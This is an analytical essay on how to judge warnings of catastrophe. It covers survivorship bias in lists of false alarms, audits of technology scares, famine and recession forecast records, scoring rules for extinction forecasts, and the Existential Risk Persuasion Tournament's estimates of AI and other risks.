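Some episodes could go on either list. Ng lists electricity among the beneficial inventions that caused alarm. In 1889 John Feeks, a telegraph lineman in New York, touched what should have been a low-voltage wire and died in the tangle of cables over the street. New Yorkers demanded that the lighting companies bury their wires. Their alarm was justified, but a newspaper clipping about it could easily be mistaken for an example of irrational fear.

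This kind of collecting can greatly distort a base rate. Suppose newspapers carried 200 warnings about new technologies, and 60 of them, or 30%, came true. A compiler of mistakes finds half of the 140 false warnings and accidentally includes two true ones. Fewer than 3% of the 72 warnings on the resulting list came true. A reader who knew the compiler's selection rates could recover the true rate. False warnings had a 1 in 2 chance of being listed and true ones a 1 in 30 chance, so the reader could multiply the list's odds of 2 to 70 by 15 to get 30 to 70, or 30%. If the compiler had left out every true warning, this correction would not work, and the reader would have to go back to the newspapers.

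### The Argument from Overestimation

In 2023 a writer posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as stepanlos named the reasoning behind these lists the Argument from Overestimation. The argument is that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, and AI is a new technology, so people probably overestimate its risks.

The essay attributes this argument to Andreessen and to Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who, like Hinton, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. That June, LeCun had publicly debated in Toronto whether AI research threatens humanity's existence. He recalled that Socrates opposed writing and that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press. He also mentioned Anslow's site and an old fear that passengers would not be able to breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour.

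Lists of mistaken warnings include writing, printing and trains because those technologies turned out to be safe. They leave out airships, which were too dangerous for mass transport, as some people warned, and food additives that turned out to cause cancer. Stepanlos calls this survivorship bias. The examples support only the claim that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe. Applying that claim to AI requires already knowing that AI is safe, so on this view the argument assumes what it sets out to prove.

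The criticism of the examples is fair, but the conclusion drawn from it is a little too strong. People may well exaggerate most risks, and a badly chosen sample does not rule that out. A sceptic who counted all the warnings, including those about airships, and found that most were exaggerated would have a respectable argument. LeCun and Andreessen offered no such count. Andreessen does concede that many new technologies "have led to bad outcomes", in a passage quoted in bakingpixel's blog post *a16z* (2023).

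A commenter thought that stepanlos had missed how technologies become safe. There are far more wrong ways to build an engine than right ones, and engineers found the right ones by trial and error. Fire has escaped from engines many times, so vehicles now have firewalls, and even combat jets carry equipment to put fires out, despite the extra weight. The commenter believed people could make AI safe in the same way, as long as they can try many designs and clean up after the bad ones.

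This is a better argument than LeCun's list, but its conclusion is different. If engineers made engines safe after many fires, the people who warned about fires were right about the early engines. The history then suggests that people are good at repairing dangerous technologies, not that they overestimate the danger. The commenter also noted that the comparison might fail, because those who expect doom think an AI system could gain such an advantage that it kills or disempowers people before they can react. In reply, stepanlos said that grouping AI with technologies that people could correct step by step assumes the point in dispute. Someone could use airships, which nobody managed to make safe, to argue about as well that AI will be unsafe and beyond repair.

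LeCun had made the engineering argument himself when Griffiths (2023) interviewed him before the debate. He compared making AI safe to making turbojets safe, which took enormous effort. If people can't make AI safe, he thought, they won't build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars and on Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket. Both are examples of what the lists leave out. Anyone who warned in the 1950s that nuclear cars would spread radiation everywhere never saw the warning come true, because the cars never went into use.

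### An audit of false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner checked what happened to the entries on lists like these. Critics of environmental and health regulation often complain that officials restrict harmless things out of caution. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. Most came from four works.

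They accepted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it. They borrowed that phrase from climate science, where it means a confidence of 67% or more. They relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, and on journal articles where neither had reported. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

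| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Still uncertain | 32 | mobile phones, genetically modified crops |
| Real risk | 28 | acid rain, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
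| False alarm | 4 | saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu in 1976, a maize blight in 1971 |

The figure of four is easy to misuse because it counts only false alarms that led to regulation. Large studies found no link between autism and the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine, so anyone scoring predictions would call that warning a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no government restricted the vaccine. Counting all eleven unregulated alarms as false raises the total to 15 of the 88, or 17%. If every uncertain case also proved harmless, the total would be 47, or 53%. Even then, 28 of the 88 cases, nearly a third, would be risks that other people had listed as mistakes but Hansen and Tickner judged to be real.

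That number is also in dispute. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that an earlier version of the audit treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. For example, it took an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. Criteria like these could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why the audit found so few false alarms.

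The Scientific Alliance, in a commentary on the Cambridge Network website, called the whole volume political and complained that the confidence threshold depended on Hansen and Tickner's judgement. It wrongly claimed that they had classed the MMR scare as uncertain. But it had a point about the definition, which excludes any scare that spreads without official action, however much harm it does. The MMR scare led many British parents to leave their children unvaccinated. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

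The audit also doesn't score warnings on how much harm they predicted. Sceptics had argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. In 1996 a federal assessment found that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid had harmed sensitive ones, especially the high-altitude spruce and fir forests of the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner therefore count acid rain as a real risk. Someone who had predicted the death of most American forests would get the same mark as someone who had predicted exactly what happened. A record that ignores the size of past errors is of limited use for judging a new forecast that everyone will die.

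The audit also does not measure how often warnings are wrong, because Hansen and Tickner started from complaints about false alarms and checked how many held up. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings of real harm. But the agency's first volume contained only ignored warnings, because its editors had asked industry for examples of false alarms and no suitable ones emerged. A fair comparison would start from the warnings before their outcomes were known, as studies that count both hits and false alarms try to do.

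### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning that people acted on can be hard to score, as the case of nitrites in cured meat shows. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, react with other substances in the body to form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. American regulators considered a ban. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal kind of food poisoning, and nobody had found another preservative that did everything they did. So in 1978 the Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders the reaction. It also began testing bacon, and within a year nearly all of it was free of confirmable nitrosamines. About twenty years later, the nitrite left in cured meat was a fifth of what it had been.

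Lieberman and Kwon's 1998 catalogue of health scares, one of the audit's four main sources, lists nitrites among the greatest unfounded scares of recent times. Hansen and Tickner reply that the government and the food industry had managed the risk sensibly. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about how many people would have become ill if producers had carried on as before, which nobody can observe.

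The warning is most fairly read as a claim that some people would get cancer if producers kept curing meat this way. Producers changed their methods, so the lack of an obvious wave of cancers neither refutes nor confirms it. Investigators could check the mechanism, and the chemistry was as the scientists had described. The warning deserves credit for identifying the hazard, but the number of deaths it implied should stay unscored.

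The warning about the ozone layer is easier to score because the damage began before governments acted. Critics of regulation were still calling it an overreaction in 1994, although scientists had by then measured a seasonal ozone hole over Antarctica and countries had agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. Hansen and Tickner list it as a real risk. Forecasts of how many skin cancers would have followed without the agreement still depend on models, since that outcome never occurred.

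A simple calculation shows how much the chance of prevention matters. Suppose a good forecaster warns of disasters that would happen 90% of the time if nobody acted, and a poor forecaster warns of disasters that would happen 5% of the time. If nobody can do anything, the failure of one disaster to arrive has a probability of 0.1 for the good forecaster and 0.95 for the poor one, so it favours the hypothesis that the forecaster is poor by 9.5 to 1. Now suppose there is a 70% chance that people act on the warning and prevent the disaster:

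good forecaster: 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.73

poor forecaster: 1 − 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.985

The failure now favours the poor forecaster by only about 1.3 to 1.

Anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the warning prevented the disaster, but the claim can be tested by looking at places where nobody acted. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the virus of 1918, and one of them died. Experts unanimously advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole population. The programme reached about 40 million of 200 million Americans before officials suspended it because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease. The flu did not return that winter anywhere in the world. Vaccinating Americans can't explain why the flu was absent from other continents, so the warning was a false alarm, even if Hansen and Tickner are right that the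 decision was defensible on the evidence Ford had.

The Year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Programmers spent more than a decade correcting software that stored years as two digits, and when little went wrong on 1 January, many people decided the fear had been silly. To find out whether they were right, one would have to compare repaired systems with similar ones left alone.

### What research can put back

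Hansen and Tickner could reopen their 88 cases, and Cox could challenge the verdicts, because people had gone on living near the waste sites and using the sweeteners, and scientists had studied them. After an extinction, nobody would be left to reopen a case or challenge a verdict.

Since people are still here, however, no compiler can have left a fulfilled extinction prediction off a list. A taste for embarrassing mistakes can only affect which failures get in. A preacher who named the day makes a better story than a physicist who worried privately for a month and then found an error in the calculation, so the lists probably make past forecasters look sillier than they were. Adding the missing serious predictions could help the sceptics. The earlier calculation used ten serious and independent predictions and gave an upper bound of 26% on the chance that such a prediction comes true. If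 historians found thirty more such failures, the bound would fall to about 7%.

Even some extinction predictions could have described real dangers that people then prevented. This can't explain why most of the religious predictions failed, since no human precaution could have stopped the Last Judgment. Warnings about nuclear war are a better candidate, because governments heard them and negotiated arms treaties. Historians can study the records of those negotiations to judge how much fear of annihilation influenced the negotiators, though they are unlikely to agree. The same problem will arise with AI. If people take a warning seriously enough to remove the danger, someone could later list it as a failed prediction.

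## What a record of smaller catastrophes shows

People survive famines, wars and financial crashes, and can check afterwards who predicted them. Predictions of these sub-extinction catastrophes can therefore form a two-sided record, one in which both successes and failures could have been recorded. Researchers have compiled such records for technology scares, famines and recessions, and the forecasters in them made quite different mistakes.

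### Four outcomes

Suppose a country's famine office decides, before each harvest, whether to issue a warning for each district. After 1,000 decisions, its record looks like this (the numbers are invented).

| | Famine followed | No famine followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office warned | 40 hits | 60 false alarms | 100 |
| Office did not warn | 10 misses | 890 quiet periods | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

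A hit is a warning that came true, and a miss is a disaster nobody warned of. A quiet period has neither a warning nor a disaster.

A donor deciding whether to believe the latest warning needs the top row, which shows that 40 of the 100 warnings came true, or 40%. A farmer who wants to know whether the office will warn of the next famine needs the first column, which shows that it warned of 40 of the 50 famines, or 80%. It is therefore true both that most of the office's warnings were wrong and that it warned of most famines.

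Either figure is easy to improve at the expense of the other. If the office warned before every harvest, it would catch every famine, but only 5% of its warnings would come true. If it warned only once, in the most obvious case, that warning might come true, but the office would miss 49 famines.

The share of warnings that come true also depends on how common the disaster is. This office warns before 80% of famines and before about 6.3% of harvests that turn out well, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of about 12.7. The odds of famine here are 1 to 19 before a warning, and a warning raises the probability to 40%. In a country where one harvest in 1,000 fails, only about 1.3% of an equally skilled office's warnings would come true, and the office would look alarmist. So a long run of false alarms about a rare disaster doesn't show that the forecaster has no skill, although it is a good reason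 not to panic at the next warning.

In a table of extinction predictions, the column for disasters that happened would always be empty, because nobody would be left to see an entry in it. Anslow's clippings are almost all false alarms, while the European agency's first volume covers almost only warnings of disasters that did happen.

### Examples on both sides

In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complained that nobody had counted both sides, and he offered examples instead of a count. He thought prophecies of mass death had come true for the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. He listed tobacco, lead in petrol, the painkiller OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the tensions in Europe before 1914 as dangers that people took too lightly.

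His examples show that some warnings came true, but he names the disasters and not the people who predicted them. Who they were and what they said matters, because a disaster that nobody predicted counts as a miss. Lead in petrol counts as a hit, since scientists warned about it and others ignored them. Tension before 1914 could count as either, depending on whom one reads.

Alexander distrusts single examples because, as with a compiler's list, anyone who goes looking for them will find some. Someone who wants signs that Russia will beat Ukraine, for example, can point to its good tanks. He admits that his own side also argues from single examples. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander had thought this a good lesson in humility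 until he noticed that it has the same form as the argument about coffee.

In *the doomers were right* (2025), the blogger algon33 uses the sceptics' own examples to argue that television and the internet did damage people's ability to read complex works, and that coffee shops did breed revolution. Alexander had said in a footnote that meetings in coffee houses contributed to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution. A king who feared coffee houses was therefore right, while a doctor who feared that coffee caused pancreatic cancer was wrong, so an entry listed only as "coffee" could count either way.

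In the comments, one reader objected that the examples were hand-picked. The reader noted that people had also predicted that Dungeons & Dragons would lead to satanism and that the Year 2000 bug would cause mass death, and that some had expected the Rapture the month before. Sceptics, the reader wrote, claim that people tend to overestimate the threat from new things, not that new things never do harm, and answering them would require unbiased data. Someone replied that hand-picked cases were enough, because the post only had to dispel the impression that doomsayers are always wrong.

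Another commenter doubted that some of the warnings had been right. The things people had warned about were often stages in a change already under way, so the decline might have come without them. To count a warning about television as correct, one would have to know how well people would read if nobody had invented television.

### Counting technology scares

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur studied how people can tell early on how seriously to take a new health warning. He used 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had described in a 1977 book. Mazur chose old cases because, a generation later, scientists knew more and had changed their judgement on many of them. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

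That makes 58% of the warnings true, compared with the 3% or so that someone compiling mistakes would find. If the 31 cases were a random sample of such controversies, the overall share of true warnings would probably be between about 41% and 74%. The sample was not quite random, because warnings that everyone ignored or immediately accepted never became controversies. But Lawless chose cases that had caused a public dispute, which is a much fairer test than choosing silly warnings.

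The figure is far from the four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner confirmed among 88, although Mazur's book was one of their main sources. Their count left out alarms that never led to regulation, and neither count includes hazards that nobody warned of. A harmful product that nobody complained about caused no controversy, so Mazur's cases can't be used to estimate what share of hazards drew a warning.

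He then looked for early features that distinguished true warnings from false ones. The source was the best indicator. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared when the news was not already full of health scares. How hard journalists or campaigners had pushed a story made no difference. This is relevant to disputes about alarmism, in which one side tends to take heavy coverage as a sign of hype and the other as a sign of importance.

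J.W. Anderson, reviewing the book in the environmental policy magazine Resources, pointed to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* as an awkward case. Carson's book, which warned about the pesticide DDT, was arguably the most important event in the rise of the modern environmental movement. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers already had in mind a recent false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a recent true one about the drug thalidomide. So her warning lacked both of Mazur's marks of a true one. Mazur also derived the marks from his 31 cases, and they might work less well on new ones.

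### Famine projections

Famine forecasters leave a better record, because they publish on a schedule whether or not they are worried. The United States set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa. Its analysts rate each area on a five-point scale (minimal hunger, stressed, crisis, emergency, famine) and project the ratings for the months ahead. Governments and aid agencies use these projections to decide where to send food.

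*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti and colleagues, 2024) checked reports from 2016 onwards for 24 African countries and Yemen. It compared each report's projection for the next few months with the rating in the following report, and the two agreed 78% of the time. That was only slightly better than assuming that every area would stay as it was, which gave 76%. Copying the rating from the same season a year earlier gave 67%.

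So for every 100 areas, the analysts got about two more right than someone who copied the last map. This measure of accuracy includes correct projections of quiet periods, which make up most of the record. Uganda is usually well fed, and projections there were right about 92% of the time. They were right 57% of the time in Somalia and 60% in South Sudan, where fighting broke out with little warning. A 2021 validation by Backer and Billing, covering 25 countries, also found 84% accuracy overall, but accuracy fell sharply in severe food crises.

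The errors also tend to go in one direction when the forecast is grim. *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) compares FEWS NET in Somalia from 2017 to 2025 with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of 16 organisations that uses the same scale.

| Projections for Somalia | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the later rating | 61.8% | 64.5% |
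| Too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Too mild | 11.6% | 13.6% |

When either system projected an emergency, milder conditions followed more often than an emergency did. Seyffer and colleagues think this is reasonable, since failing to predict a famine does more harm than sending grain that isn't needed. It also resembles the pattern that sceptics complain about, in which the worst forecasts are the least likely to come true.

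Some of these apparent false alarms may have prevented the hunger they projected, as the nitrite warnings may have prevented cancers. In June 2020 the United Nations released money for Somalia because of projected hunger after floods, locusts and the pandemic, and any hunger the money prevented counts as a forecasting error in the table above. In 2011, FEWS NET gave early and accurate warning of a famine in Somalia, and that warning counts as an unambiguous hit because decision-makers did not act on it. Scores like these therefore make forecasters look more accurate when donors ignore their warnings.

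### Recessions that almost nobody forecast

Economists make the opposite mistake. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) uses the average private-sector growth forecast for each of 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counts a recession whenever output shrank over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or about 12%. Recessions are common enough, and economists publish forecasts often enough, for the record to include all four combinations of forecast and outcome.

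| | April of the year before | October of the year itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 5 | 118 |
| False alarms | 8 | 33 |
| Misses | 148 | 35 |
| Quiet years | 1,145 | 1,120 |
| Share of forecast recessions that happened | 38% | 78% |
| Share of recessions that were forecast | 3% | 77% |

In the April forecasts, economists were right about whether there would be a recession 88.1% of the time. Somebody who never forecast one would have been right 88.3% of the time. A forecast of recession was still informative, because it raised the probability of one from 11.7% to 38%. When economists forecast no recession, the probability fell only to 11.4%. Even in October, with the year almost over, they missed 35 of 153 recessions.

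Official forecasters did no better. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) failed to predict 147 of the 153 slumps in its forecasts from April of the year before. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports another count, by an analyst named Brigden, that starts in 1988 and includes small economies such as Nauru. In that count, the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of slumps by the spring of the year they began.

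An and colleagues suggest that economists may lack either the information to forecast recessions or the incentive, since a wrong forecast may hurt a forecaster more than a correct one would help. They lean towards a lack of information because economists were just as slow to see booms coming, and forecasting good news does not put a reputation at risk. The 148 misses are failures of the consensus, and individual forecasters may well have given warnings in some of those years. An average of twenty growth forecasts falls below zero only if the pessimists outweigh everyone else, so it would hide a single forecaster's warning.

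The famine and recession records count against the claim that people generally exaggerate danger. Year-ahead recession forecasts produced 8 false alarms and 148 misses, whereas famine analysts in Somalia were about twice as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Famine analysts work for people who would rather send food too early than too late, while economists who forecast a slump that doesn't come look foolish in front of clients. A sceptic who wants to discount a new warning as exaggerated has to say which of these positions the forecaster is in, and some forecasters, such as a lone prophet with a book to sell, are in neither.

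### One good call

Pessimists hidden by an average become famous when they turn out to be right. After 2008, newspapers sought out the economists who had predicted the crash, and many readers assumed that these economists were better at forecasting in general. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that this habit is misleading because always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy if people check forecasts only after one occurs.

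They showed this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster knew everything about each outcome that could be known in advance. A second, whom they called the extremist, had the same knowledge but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large bias when outcomes typically vary by about 1. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the first forecaster's error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16. Judging forecasters on only those outcomes is like reading only the column of the famine table where famine followed, which leaves out false alarms.

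Forecasters who know they will be judged only when a disaster happens have a reason to exaggerate, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out. They get credit if the disaster comes, and nobody looks at the forecast if it doesn't. Specialists still make this mistake when they evaluate forecasts. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), some recent comparisons of weather models score them only on occasions when extreme weather occurred.

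The same habit can get forecasters punished for not raising an alarm. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian town of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison, in a case about their failure to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened, which means reading the famine table along its rows.

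Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, used a Wall Street Journal survey of roughly 50 economists to test whether people who correctly predict unusual events are good forecasters. According to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), the study covered forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. The economist who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, says that this economist's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

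He gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists to foresee high inflation in the last period of the data. Sohn credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian company that could not make its $250 jeans fast enough. In the previous two periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

An invented example shows how a correct extreme prediction can be a sign of poor judgment. Suppose 20 bold economists predict extreme outcomes at random and 30 others are careful, and an extreme outcome occurs in 10 rounds out of 100. Each bold economist predicts one 50 times and is right 5 times. Each careful economist predicts one twice and is right once. The bold group has 100 hits and the careful group has 30, so about three quarters of the correct predictions are guesses. Only 10% of the bold group's extreme predictions come true, compared with half of the careful group's. Someone who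 saw the false alarms as well as the hits could easily tell the groups apart.

This evidence is limited, because an inflation rate 20% above the average forecast is far from a catastrophe and three years is a short record. Average error is also a harsh way to judge people whose job is to warn of rare disasters, since they will be wrong most of the time. FT Alphaville adds that a forecast can be useful for its reasoning. Nouriel Roubini, an economist known for gloomy predictions, explained in a 2006 talk at the IMF how a fall in house prices could spread through the financial system. That explanation would have been useful even if the recession had been mild.

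### The bombing warnings of 1932

Outside the statistics, most famous warnings are partly right. When the British Parliament debated disarmament in 1932, several speakers said the next war would destroy civilisation. Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium quotes Baldwin and also Clement Attlee, a Labour politician and future prime minister, who saw no defence against air attack and thought civilisation would be "wiped out" unless governments restrained such attacks. Another member, Frederick Seymour Cocks, expected an arms race, then war, then revolution. The war came seven years later and tested every speaker's forecast.

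| Forecast in 1932 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| If disarmament failed, nations would arm and then fight | Europe went to war in 1939 | Right |
| Few of the older members would see another great war | It began within seven years | Wrong |
| Air forces would attack cities | Bombers devastated London, Dresden and Tokyo, among others | Right |
| Aircraft would do more than any other force to end civilisation | New weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused under a tenth of deaths | Wrong |
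| War would wipe out European civilisation | About 7% of Europeans died, and up to 40% in the worst places | Wrong |

Baldwin's warning was a false alarm as he phrased it, but read as a warning that another great war would ruin Europe's cities and kill millions, it was one of the century's most successful predictions. A sceptic could honestly list it as a failure, and a believer could honestly list it as a success. Landau-Taylor thinks the doomsayers felt vindicated after 1945 without having earned it, because the Thirty Years' War had killed about the same share of Europeans with pikes and muskets. He does credit those who foresaw the bombing of cities, although they overestimated what it would achieve.

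Attlee's forecast is the easiest to judge, because he said what would have to happen first. Governments did not restrain air warfare, so his condition was met, but civilisation survived. We cannot say that the warnings of 1932 prevented the disaster, since the war they warned about took place. The speakers were good at seeing which danger was coming but much too pessimistic about what would be left afterwards.

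One case can't show that this is typical. Landau-Taylor chose it for an essay arguing that people are too ready to expect an apocalypse, and somebody writing about complacency could choose the statesmen who expected no war. But the case does suggest scoring forecasters separately on whether they foresaw the danger and whether they judged its size correctly. Someone who cites the record as evidence that a new danger is real should not also cite it as evidence of how large the danger is.

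### Lost warnings and remembered ones

A two-sided record avoids the selection effect only to the extent that witnesses and their papers survive. The eruption model shows how much the loss of witnesses distorts the record. Suppose a disaster has an even chance of happening. If it kills 7% of people (Q = 0.93), as the Second World War did in Europe, about 48% of those alive afterwards will have it in their past, so the distortion is small. If it kills 40% (Q = 0.6), the figure is 37.5%. The record becomes nearly as one-sided as the extinction tally only when a disaster kills about nine people in ten.

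If Thomas is right, a reader who counts survival as evidence need not correct for this when estimating how often such disasters happen. Lost archives are harder to deal with, because the disaster stays in the history books while the warning disappears. If somebody in Baghdad wrote in 1257 that the Mongols would destroy the city, the letter may have burned in the sack. A historian would then record a miss instead of a hit. Suppose fire destroyed half the warnings that came true in the invented famine table and none of the others. The record would show 20 hits, 60 false alarms and 30 misses. The share of warnings that came true would seem to fall from 40% to 25%, and the share of famines with a warning from 80% to 40%.

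Even modern records become less complete in a crisis. Somalia had a long drought from 2021 to 2023, but Seyffer and colleagues had to leave out the IPC's ratings for June 2021 to July 2022 because they were available only for larger areas than the study needed. In 2025 cuts to American aid shut FEWS NET down for a time. Both evaluations also compare a system's projections with ratings the same system published later, so they are not fully independent tests of the forecasts.

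Hindsight distorts the record in the other direction, because people search old speeches after a disaster and find hints of it. If readers of the famine office's letters later counted vague remarks as warnings in five of the ten missed cases, the office would appear to have caught 90% of famines. Nobody searches the speeches made before an ordinary harvest for similar remarks, so the number of false alarms stays at 60. The errors from burned archives and generous readings could cancel out, but there is no reason to expect that they do, and the size of each probably varies from one disaster to another.

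Forecasts written down in advance with a date and a definition are the best protection against selection. The recession record and FEWS NET have them, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its forecasters for dated probabilities of much larger catastrophes. Mazur's controversies have a clear starting list but no misses, and the speeches of 1932 have neither a starting list nor misses. But the good records cover the most common disasters. Economies shrink in about one year in eight, so economists have had 153 recessions to forecast. In Somalia, famine made up less than 3% of the projections of emergency or worse, and Seyffer and colleagues could not draw a reliable conclusion about how often the famine projections came true.

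## Whether accuracy on smaller catastrophes carries over to extinction

Records of famines and recessions could bear on extinction in two ways. Forecasters who do well on questions with known outcomes might be trusted to estimate the chance that everyone will die, but this requires some way to check an extinction forecast. The rate of disasters that killed 1% or 10% of humanity might also indicate how often to expect one that kills everybody, if the relationship between a disaster's size and its frequency holds far beyond any disaster on record.

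### Scoring a forecast that can only fail

In the famine office's table, an extinction forecast could only be recorded as a false alarm or a quiet period. Forecasters who correctly warn of extinction get no credit, which affects what a sensible forecaster will say.

Forecasting tournaments usually mark people with a scoring rule. One of the commonest, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster honestly believes that an event has a 10% chance of happening, and announces a probability of x. On average she should expect a score of

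0.1 × (1 − x)² + 0.9 × x²

Her expected score is lowest when x is 10%, so she does best by announcing what she believes. But if the event is extinction, nobody will be alive to give her the first part of the score. That leaves 0.9 × x², which is lowest when x is zero. Whatever she believes, she does best by announcing that extinction is impossible. Judging forecasters only when no disaster came therefore rewards playing the danger down. Lerch and colleagues found the opposite effect when forecasters are judged only after a disaster, which rewards exaggeration.

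Survival is only weak evidence about who was right when the estimates are low. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and another puts it at 1%. If people are still here in 2100, that favours the lower estimate by 0.99 to 0.94, or about 1.05 to 1. Humanity would have to survive 58 independent periods like this one for the ratio to reach 20 to 1.

### A bet paid in advance

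Bets on extinction have the same defect, because anyone who correctly bets that it will happen won't be alive to collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got round this by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

The bet is a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year above inflation, because the amount he owes doubles over the 13 years between the two payments. He does not have to repay it if everyone is dead. The terms therefore don't directly give a probability of doom. Yudkowsky breaks even at a 50% chance of doom only if interest is ignored.

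Nobody would have to repay an ordinary loan if the world ended either. If a bank would have lent Yudkowsky the money at a lower rate, he should have borrowed from the bank, however likely he thought the end was. Caplan's other investments would also be worthless to him if the world ended, so he only had to compare the 5.5% return with what he could earn elsewhere and decide whether he trusted Yudkowsky to pay.

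Beliefs still matter indirectly, since somebody who expects to die by 2030 has more reason to borrow and spend now. But people who are impatient or short of cash also have more reason to borrow, so the interest rate is an imprecise measure of what the borrower thinks about AI. The bet did at least record a cause and a date, so people in 2030 will be able to confirm the result, but only if Yudkowsky lost.

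### Predicting one another

Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2021 called reciprocal scoring. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately on a question that nobody can answer in time, and the organisers score each group on how closely it predicts the other's estimate. If you believe the chance is 5% and think the other group is careful and well informed, you should expect it to arrive at about 5% too, so your best answer is what you believe. The organisers can score it the same week.

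The method fails when people know too much about one another's views. If you believe the chance is 5% but know that the other group thinks such worries are silly, you will score better by predicting that it will say 0.1%. Two groups with the same blind spot will also earn excellent scores, because they will agree closely.

The largest study of extinction forecasts measured "intersubjective accuracy", meaning how well people predicted the views of other participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This might mean that better judges are less worried, or equally that people with moderate views find it easier to guess what a group will think.

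Questions of this kind are also easy to misread. A panel member who predicts that 30% of the other members will choose an outcome is not giving that outcome a 30% probability. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report on the panel of AI experts announced in *Introducing LEAP* because of an error involving a question framed this way.

### The tournament

The study was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds, and they could earn money by being persuasive.

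| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of people die within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction | 6% | 1% |

Few people changed their estimates. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that the estimates partly reflect a general sense of how dangerous the world is. Separate knowledge of viruses and warheads would probably not push people's estimates in the same direction so often.

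The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement suspected that experts who agree to spend months arguing about the end of the world are more open than most to the idea that it might be near.

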